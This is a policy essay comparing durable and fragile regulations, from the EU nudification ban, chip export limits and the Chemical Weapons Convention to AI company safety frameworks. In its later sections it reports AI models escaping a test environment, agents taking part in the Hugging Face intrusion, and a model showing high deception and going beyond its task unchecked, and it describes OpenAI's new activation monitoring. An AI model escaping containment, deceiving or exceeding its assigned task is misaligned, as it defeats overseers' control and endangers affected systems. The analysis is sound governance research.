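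The politics changed in January, after people had been using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce nude images of women and children on a large scale. The 57 members made their call on 15 January, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X eleven days later under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

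The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the new ban by citing "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption. This is only partly convincing. The Commission published its first draft of the Act six months after Sensity's report, and legislators finished the text after Lakatos's count, so either could have listed the practice then.

Banning nudification also required a bill, because the Commission must review Article 5 every year but cannot add an entry by itself. It had proposed an omnibus of amendments to the Act in November 2025 for other reasons, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the proposal did not include the ban. The Council and Parliament each inserted one in March. They were in a hurry to pass the omnibus before August, when the high-risk duties it postponed would otherwise have begun.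 Without the omnibus, the ban would have had to wait for a new proposal from the Commission.

### What the 2026 ban covers

The new entry forbids companies to market or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second entry does the same for systems that make child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the negotiations for Parliament, called the measure an "outright ban" in Parliament's announcement. The text is more qualified because the two institutions had agreed to frame the prohibitions narrowly and spare harmless systems, according to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

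A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it. The second condition matters for products with many lawful uses, such as Grok. For these products, the ban is in effect a technical mandate, since a provider with good enough safeguards may keep selling the product. Under the law's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse. Unlike a fixed list of filters, this standard should rise as filters improve.

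On the day the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began to apply, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The sites mainly relied on a checkbox where users confirmed they had consent. The one site that had gone down was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

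One day is too short to judge enforcement. Providers face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and the Commission immediately asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). If the sites stay up, the failure will at least be easy to see, because anyone can visit the sites and count them.

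Checking a site's safeguards is harder than checking whether it is online. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who did not exist, to avoid abusing a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude for free. But the law protects identifiable people, so a provider could claim that its filter would have stopped a real photograph. The investigators therefore suggest a legal safe harbour for tests that use pictures donated by volunteers.

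The wording also leaves gaps that new methods could widen. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an Alibaba model family whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model at home for personal use is not a "deployer" under the Act, so only criminal and privacy law apply to them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the ban should cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which link to an undressing app from a page about a named woman. A gateway site can avoid the ban as written because it supplies no AI system itself. The study found 22 members of the European Parliament on such pages.

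### American limits on exporting computers

A numerical limit is clearer than a list, and an exporter can check it without a lawyer. In the 1990s the United States restricted sales of fast computers that might help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996 a company needed a licence to sell a machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in about 50 countries, including China and Russia. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS.

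Congress then made the numbers harder to change. From 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, and the president had to wait 180 days before a higher notification level could take effect. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, a typical machine became about 26 percent faster during the wait.

In 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and home users that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Apple made an advertisement about the restriction, showing the computer surrounded by tanks. Manufacturers complained, and the government raised the limit for civilian buyers to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, 27 times its level six years earlier.

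The same limit was also failing quietly, because a buyer could link many permitted machines into a cluster that outperformed a forbidden one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, called the control system ineffective, partly for this reason. Raising the limit satisfied the companies that had complained, but it did nothing to stop buyers from building clusters and let them use more powerful machines to do so.

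### American limits on exporting AI chips

On 7 October 2022, the United States returned to numerical limits, this time for the chips that train AI models. Exporters needed a licence to send China a chip that reached both of two limits, and officials would normally refuse it. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handled. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's connection to other chips.

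Nvidia's A100 chip performs up to 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its processing score was 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia had to lower just one of these figures. A month later it disclosed the A800, which had the A100's processing power but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it did the same with its newer H100 to make the H800.

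The H800's slower connection between chips made it harder to train one model on thousands of them, though good engineering could recover much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then the H800 had been under export controls for more than a year, but the controls didn't stop companies from using chips they already owned.

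The October 2023 revision dropped the connection test. A chip now needed a licence if its processing score reached 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and packed enough processing into each square millimetre. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one. Officials had thus anticipated the problem posed by the twenty small models in the invented rule on model size, and by computer clusters before that.

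Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below a lower limit of 2,400 that applied to less dense chips. It could move data in and out of memory faster than the H100, which helps a model generate long answers. The limit was designed around training, so when reasoning models arrived and inference grew more important, the H20 became much more useful than its score suggested.

The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, and reversed that decision in the summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores about 15,800, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. The 4,800 limit still determines which chips need a licence, but officials no longer presume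 they will refuse one for a chip that scores three times as high.

The effectiveness of the controls is disputed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls them "incredibly successful" and cites a projection that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also quotes Chinese executives who blame the controls for their shortage of chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the executives' complaints are good evidence that the controls had an effect.

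The same paper says American models are "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It attributes the small gap to talent, loopholes in the controls and Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Limits on chips don't prevent distillation. The controls therefore seem to have held up fairly well as a restriction on chips but less well at their purpose, which was to restrict what Chinese models can do.

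### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The most durable of these bans, the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses neither lists nor numbers in its central definition. It has been in force since 1997 and now binds 193 states. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against poison, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The Convention's lists, known as schedules, only determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors must watch, so a chemical that is on no schedule can still be a forbidden weapon.

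Novichok nerve agents tested this design. Soviet chemists developed them in secret, and they were on no schedule when someone used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attack still violated the Convention. The member states added Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019, effective June 2020. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the Convention also prohibited, although the new entries did not list it.

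The criterion works just as well for old chemicals. Chlorine is on no schedule because the world uses it to clean drinking water, but Syrian forces broke the Convention when they dropped it on people. AI could make the criterion more important. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had changed a model designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it generated them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic. Nobody could update a list of banned chemicals that quickly, but the criterion already covers any new molecule made for killing.

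The Chemical Weapons Convention's record depends on inspection as well as wording. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can enter declared plants and take samples. They verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, finishing in 2023. Measuring quantities helps them distinguish permitted research from weapons production, because a laboratory that studies antidotes might need grams of nerve agent but has no use for a tonne.

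The purpose test is also stable, because new chemistry changes the ways to poison people but not what counts as poisoning. The hardest disputes have been over the exception for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The member states did not decide until 2021 that police may not spray such drugs, which act on the central nervous system.

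Finally, nerve agents have almost no lawful market, so no large industry loses money because of the ban and governments face little pressure to loosen it. When Syria and Russia violated the Convention, nearly everyone still supported the rule, and other governments could say plainly that it had been broken. The Convention did not prevent those attacks, but its definition has not gone out of date.

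### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Since 1990, British law has forbidden scientists to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Around then a faint line called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. Regulators in many countries liked the limit because anyone could check it by counting days.

For a quarter of a century, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. The lack of complaints during that time showed only that the limit was easy to obey. In 2016 two teams reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule, and pressure to change it followed quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed work beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden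 research. British law has kept the limit.

Cloning had already tested the law's definition of an embryo. The 1990 Act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", which did not obviously cover cloned embryos because they need no fertilisation. A High Court judge ruled in 2001 that they fell outside the Act, and within weeks Parliament passed an emergency ban on placing one in a woman's womb. The House of Lords, then the highest court, later read the Act according to its purpose and held that it had covered cloned embryos all along.

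Embryo models are a harder case because the 14-day limit on embryos does not clearly apply to them. Scientists build the models from stem cells, without egg or sperm, and some closely resemble an early embryo. In 2023 a team at Israel's Weizmann Institute grew models for eight days until they resembled a 14-day embryo. A model's age in days means little, because there is no fertilisation to count from and the model can skip early stages. Britain has relied on a voluntary code for this work since 2024. A laboratory can obey the limit on embryos and still study later development in models.

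Australia's law did better because it defines an embryo partly by its potential to develop. In 2021 the regulator there decided that one kind of embryo model counted as an embryo and needed a licence. This restricts models that many scientists regard as an ethical substitute for embryos. But under the Australian definition an official at least had to consider the question, whereas under the British one it was left to scientists to write a code.

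### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

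As a legal definition, this would apply too late. A regulator could confirm that a system met it only after someone had built the system, and a developer could always point to some task at which people were still better. The definition could also miss dangerous systems. It would exclude a model that outperformed every human at AI research but was worse than some people at writing poetry, even though that model might be able to build a successor that met the definition. A ban worded this way could fail quietly because every company could sincerely report that its latest model was not yet superintelligent.

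A ban by purpose would forbid work intended to produce superintelligence. It would be easy to apply now, because several leading companies openly state that goal. But they could stop stating it and describe the same work as developing better assistants. Chemical inspectors can check a factory's stated purpose against the quantity of chemicals it holds. AI inspectors would have less evidence, because training a superintelligence looks much the same from outside as training a commercial model for most of the process.

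For this reason, the detailed proposals use numbers. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and ban research that makes AI more capable or training harder to detect.

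The limit on clusters fits the limits on training reasonably well. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough for someone to notice. They could reach 10^22 in 18 days, so some runs the treaty is meant to monitor could go undetected, but those it forbids would probably be detected.

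The margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, an equally capable model could be trained within the treaty's limit after about two years. The draft therefore also restricts research. Its authors accept that advances in AI methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

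#### The argument that a ban needs the least forecasting

A technical mandate requires officials to predict which abilities will be dangerous, which tests will detect them and which safeguards will hold. The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment showed how easily such predictions fail, even inside the company that built the model. A ban on systems more capable than today's requires only the judgement that nobody yet knows how to control them. If that judgement is wrong, the benefits arrive late but governments can lift the ban, whereas if they wrongly permit a system that nobody can control, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

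This is a strong argument, and it fits Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions. But it works best for a ban set close to present practice. The further the limit is set above today's models, the more its drafters must predict about which permitted systems are safe. Even a low limit involves a prediction, since drafters who set it at 10^24 are assuming that nobody will find a way to build something dangerous with less.

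Lifting a ban may not be simple either. Chips and ideas could accumulate during the ban, so progress might jump when it ended. Larsen and colleagues feared the same of a loss limit. The delay would also harm people, such as patients who needed a drug that a better model would have helped find.

#### Verification, breadth and pressure to repeal

Inspectors could find the largest training runs today, because data centres that use hundreds of megawatts are hard to hide. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, since the same chips train models and serve customers. Research is even harder to inspect, because a better training algorithm can fit in an email. To stop it from spreading, a government would have to watch thousands of scientists, and chemical weapons inspectors have never had to police ideas in this way.

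A treaty would be too broad whichever definition it used. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so many universities and ordinary companies would have to register, and the 10^24 limit would forbid new models the size of DeepSeek's V3, which people mostly use for harmless work. The nudification ban handled a similar conflict by exempting general image generators that have adequate safeguards. That exemption would not work here, because supporters of such a treaty believe that no adequate safeguards exist.

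Pressure to repeal would probably be the hardest problem for a ban on advanced AI training. The ban on chemical weapons has lasted, but there is little lawful demand for them, while demand for better AI is enormous. The 14-day limit on embryo research met serious opposition once research reached it, and the chip controls weakened within four years even though they restricted only sales to a rival. A training ban would immediately restrict the richest companies in the countries that had to enforce it.

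A greater danger to a treaty than repeal is that governments would keep it but let its limits become outdated. Leaving a limit alone is politically easier than lowering it, and the failure would be harder to notice. A ban with a serious chance of lasting would therefore need a body that could lower the limits within months, and a purpose clause broad enough to cover methods its drafters had not thought of. That body would have more power over a profitable industry than chemical weapons inspectors have ever had.

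## Voluntary principles and company commitments

Companies rarely oppose rules they wrote themselves, so voluntary rules avoid most of the pressure that would weaken a ban on training. Governments have agreed on broad principles for AI, groups of companies have signed joint pledges, and individual companies have published safety frameworks for their own models. A jump in capability affects each of these differently because they differ in how much they promise and who can rewrite them.

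### Who can change a promise and who can say it was broken

The OECD's member governments adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The five principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and fairness, is transparent, is robust, secure and safe, and has someone accountable for it.

The joint pledges are more specific. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, gave the White House eight commitments, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to state what level of risk they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The UK government's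 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had suggested in 2023 that companies be prepared to pause in such a case.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company frameworks tend to include conditions for halting development, a testing schedule, some internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates, although each company has its own approach.

| Promise | Who can change it | How fast | Who can say it was broken |
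|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Member governments, by consensus | Five years to the first full revision | Anyone, but no body rules on a company's conduct |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody in particular, since the text has no revision procedure | No revision so far | Outside researchers and journalists, from public information |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The signatories and the host governments | No revision so far | The same outsiders, who can at least check whether a framework exists |
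| A company's own framework | The company's leaders and board | Weeks | Mainly the company and its staff |

The White House commitments have a trigger that went out of date quickly. The July 2023 text covers generative models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Small models that run on a laptop now exceed that standard. A law with the same trigger would have covered far too many models and brought complaints from thousands of developers. Nobody has complained about the pledge, because it applies only to the companies that signed it and nobody can enforce it.

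### Why principles last, and what that costs

ChatGPT, reasoning models and AI agents all appeared after the OECD adopted its five AI principles in 2019, but none of them made any of the principles obsolete. This is because the principles name values instead of techniques or numbers, and people still want AI to be fair and safe however developers build it. Only the accompanying definition of AI needed major changes. The OECD's wider revision, finished in May 2024, mostly added detail, such as a call for ways to override, repair or retire a system that behaves in undesired ways.

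Principles this broad are hard to apply to a particular release. The OECD explains its principle that "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe" as meaning that a system should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable" risks. A critic could argue that OpenAI breached this principle by releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, because agents running on the model took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could answer that testers had lowered the safeguards on those agents, that customers received a version with the safeguards on, and that the remaining risk was reasonable given the benefits. Both arguments are consistent with the text, and no one is responsible for deciding between them.

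A more dangerous release would not by itself prove that a company had broken its commitment. If its model talked a novice through making a nerve agent, the company could still say that it had not foreseen this misuse, or that the instructions were available elsewhere. The breach would be clear only if the developer itself called the release unreasonably dangerous, and even that admission might not be enough. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, but it may still go ahead, partly on the ground that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

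Principles can still influence companies through the people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, which covers 161 studies, finds that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI and made it a more routine part of their work, but often lack training, support from their organisations and tools that suit their product. Only two of the studies used controlled experiments, so the research is much better evidence of how practitioners describe their work than of whether any principle made a product safer.

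### How well companies have kept the joint pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public disclosures of all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was 52 percent in one version of the study and 54 percent in the published one. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

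The study measures whether outsiders can verify the companies' promises, and they could not verify about half of them. A careful company may score low on weight security because it does not want to describe its defences, even if its weights are hard to steal. A high overall score is also weak evidence of safety. OpenAI came first in this study, and a year later its models escaped from a test environment.

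The Seoul commitments were easier to check at first, because it was clear whether a company had published a framework. Twenty companies had signed by early 2025, and twelve had published a framework by the end of that year. But when SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52 percent. Companies also report on their own progress. OpenAI (2025) published such an update before the Paris summit of February 2025 and listed its framework as a "living document".

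The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a wider range of practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. The summer 2026 edition reported that companies had weakened their pledges to pause. This matters for the Seoul commitments too, because the signatories' most demanding promise was not to develop a model whose risks they could not control.

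Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* also gives the case for such pledges. Several people told the publication that the pledges were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of future rules in action. The scores do not refute this, because a prototype can be useful even if half the companies implement it badly, as long as someone later writes the actual rule.

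### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached certain abilities, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. PC Gamer quotes the company's original rule for when the safeguards weren't ready: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

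This was a sensible way to write rules for models that did not exist yet. In announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first. The company says the policy pushed it to develop filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, which it deployed with the other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

| Revision | Added | Loosened or dropped | Anthropic's reason |
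|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tests chosen in advance; the three-month testing interval, now six; automatic extra safeguards for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent testing crowded out better testing |
| March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
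| May 2025 | Nothing | Protection of ASL-3 models against sophisticated insiders | The main danger at this level is many people using an unguarded model, and theft matters less |
| February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, a public roadmap and some outside review | The unconditional duty to pause | A careful company that paused alone could leave the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Public notice of any redaction in a risk report | Access for all regular staff to unredacted reports, now for at least 200 people | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

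The February 2026 rewrite is the most important. Anthropic attributes it partly to thresholds that proved hard to apply. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but by the time such studies finished, stronger models were available. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, though its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and competitors to do the same.

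The other part of the explanation is that Anthropic expected the highest safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Instead, it split the policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone. Competition was also a factor, and Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

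GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without lowering any safeguard already in use. A conditional version of the commitment remains in an appendix. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show that its own risks are contained and Anthropic does not yet match them. Neither condition is likely to hold when several companies are close in capability and secretive, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either does. In April it added that it may pause in other cases too, but it did not commit to doing so.

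The definition of "highly capable" shows how much can depend on a company's own wording. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means that two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain from better algorithms, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

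In July 2026 Anthropic decided how its threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to half its normal rate but AI tools bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the rate. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall trend is steady and might continue. This is reasonable if the only worry is runaway acceleration, but less reassuring if the worry is that AI systems do much of the work and people no longer understand it. METR's central estimate in October was that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly at the threshold. Whether the threshold has been crossed could therefore depend on which earlier period Anthropic uses for comparison and how much of the gain it attributes to automation. Crossing it would make outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted risk report.

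### OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and ruled out releasing any model that scored above medium after safeguards.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed both the categories and the limit. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities, and stopped distinguishing low from medium risk. It also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, on which recent models had already reached medium risk. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would handle persuasion risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use the models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*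 (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

The first version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards to bring a model's risk down to a stated score. The second requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it is harder to show that a company has failed to do that. Fortune describes the change as a move from refusing to release anything above medium risk to releasing high-risk models if OpenAI has taken appropriate precautions. This somewhat overstates the change, because the old limit also applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

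In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the risks that the EU's Code of Practice tells signatories to assess. A year earlier, the company had dropped a similar category, persuasion, from its voluntary framework. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy. A company that does this can loosen its voluntary policy without changing what regulators can enforce, but breaking a promise in that policy may have no legal consequence.

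Under the 2025 revision, OpenAI also "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune says this clause drew criticism. Anthropic's 2026 policy rests on similar reasoning, so the least careful company could lead others to loosen their rules. If one company released a model with weak safeguards, a second could lower its own in response, and a third could cite both to justify doing the same. All three models would then be less safe, even though no company had broken a promise. Both companies have some protection against this happening silently. OpenAI says it would publicly acknowledge an adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company's mission, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on such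 a comparison.

Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: the framework applies only to specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. The events of 2026 support this objection. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework was in force, but the company's method for ranking risks depended on that mistaken estimate.

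OpenAI then changed its practices quickly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published four weeks after OpenAI announced the breach, describes a two-week pause in training models meant for release and an indefinite hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires a detector that checks the model's internal activity at every token during reinforcement learning and tool-based tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity that triggered it. The monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covers.

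At the same time, the company began rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it rated its next model, Astra, as critical for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. By the end of that month it wanted structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run could continue, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. No legislature has changed its requirements that fast. But the company's leaders could also loosen the rules they had tightened. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

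### Telling learning from retreat

Companies call their frameworks living documents, and they are right that a fixed one would have become outdated. But outsiders still need a way to tell whether a company loosened a rule because it learned something or because the rule had become inconvenient.

The most useful test of a revised commitment is to apply the old version to the new model. If the old rule would have stopped a release that the new one permits, the company should be able to point to evidence that the danger is smaller than it thought. A condition removed just before it would apply deserves more suspicion than one removed years earlier. A company that is learning should sometimes tighten a rule against its commercial interests, because the evidence will not always favour them. When it drops a safeguard, it can also publish a prediction that others can check later.

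Anthropic's move away from preselected tests looks like learning, because the replacement required the company to show that a model was safely below each threshold. It is harder to judge Anthropic's 2024 conclusion that models' ability to copy themselves, at the level it had first considered, did not need stricter safeguards. The 2026 escapes involved intrusion more than self-copying, but they make autonomy look more dangerous than it did in 2024.

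The May 2025 change on insiders had the worst timing, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard, making it easier to meet, eight days before first applying it to a model. The company's reasoning about biological misuse is plausible, since a single stolen copy is less dangerous than a flaw that thousands of users can exploit, but it offered no new measurements to support the change.

Dropping the unconditional pause was a retreat by this standard. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would be costly and might not help, not that the risk had turned out to be lower. That may be true, but the company still promises less than it did. Its supporters can say that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, though that better justifies improving a test than making an unconditional promise depend on competitors. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many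 outsiders who follow the company closely consider its commitments broken, and that some now think no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

That last conclusion goes too far. Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and published a log of every revision, so outsiders know what it gave up. OpenAI's August 2026 changes also meet the test of tightening at real cost, although they came only after a public failure.

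### The model that OpenAI held back

The best evidence for voluntary rules is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had already paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

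No American law would have stopped the release, since SB 53 does not require a model to pass any test. OpenAI gave up a planned product in a competitive market because its own results showed a kind of behaviour that lawmakers have barely begun to describe. The 2025 framework sets no High or Critical thresholds for deception, so the decision probably depended more on staff judgement than on a written limit. That flexibility helps when a new kind of problem appears.

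It also makes the decision hard to check. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing standard and interpreted the results, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have held back an earlier model that behaved the same way. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and California's investigators served their subpoena two days later. The Wall Street Journal reported the story before OpenAI confirmed it. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model, or shelved it without telling anyone why. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

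The other good evidence is that lawmakers copied the frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice later required developers to write them. Anthropic counts this as one of its policy's successes. It has an interest in saying so, but the requirements plainly resemble the frameworks, and the companies had already shown legislators that developers could meet them. SB 53 has the same weakness as the frameworks, because it lets each company choose and revise its own limits.

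### Requests for binding law

The federal government has kept the voluntary approach. President Trump's June 2026 executive order lets companies decide whether to share their models. A voluntary system is quick to start and easy to adapt to new types of model because nobody has to define which systems it covers. But a developer with an alarming model can decline to share it without breaking any rule. A later president could also cancel the order in a day, as happened to the 2023 reporting duties.

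By then some of the companies were asking for stronger government rules. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy proposals that transparency alone is no longer enough and that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, with fines that rise for repeated violations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments enact safety and security requirements and support a slower pace of development. It recommends that they begin with widely supported safeguards and strengthen the rules as capabilities change.

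In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators desks, laptops and access close to that of the company's own risk staff, and to let them publish their findings. He also asked the US government to let competitors discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he wanted had been binding in the EU since August 2025, and that he did not mention Europe.

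In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

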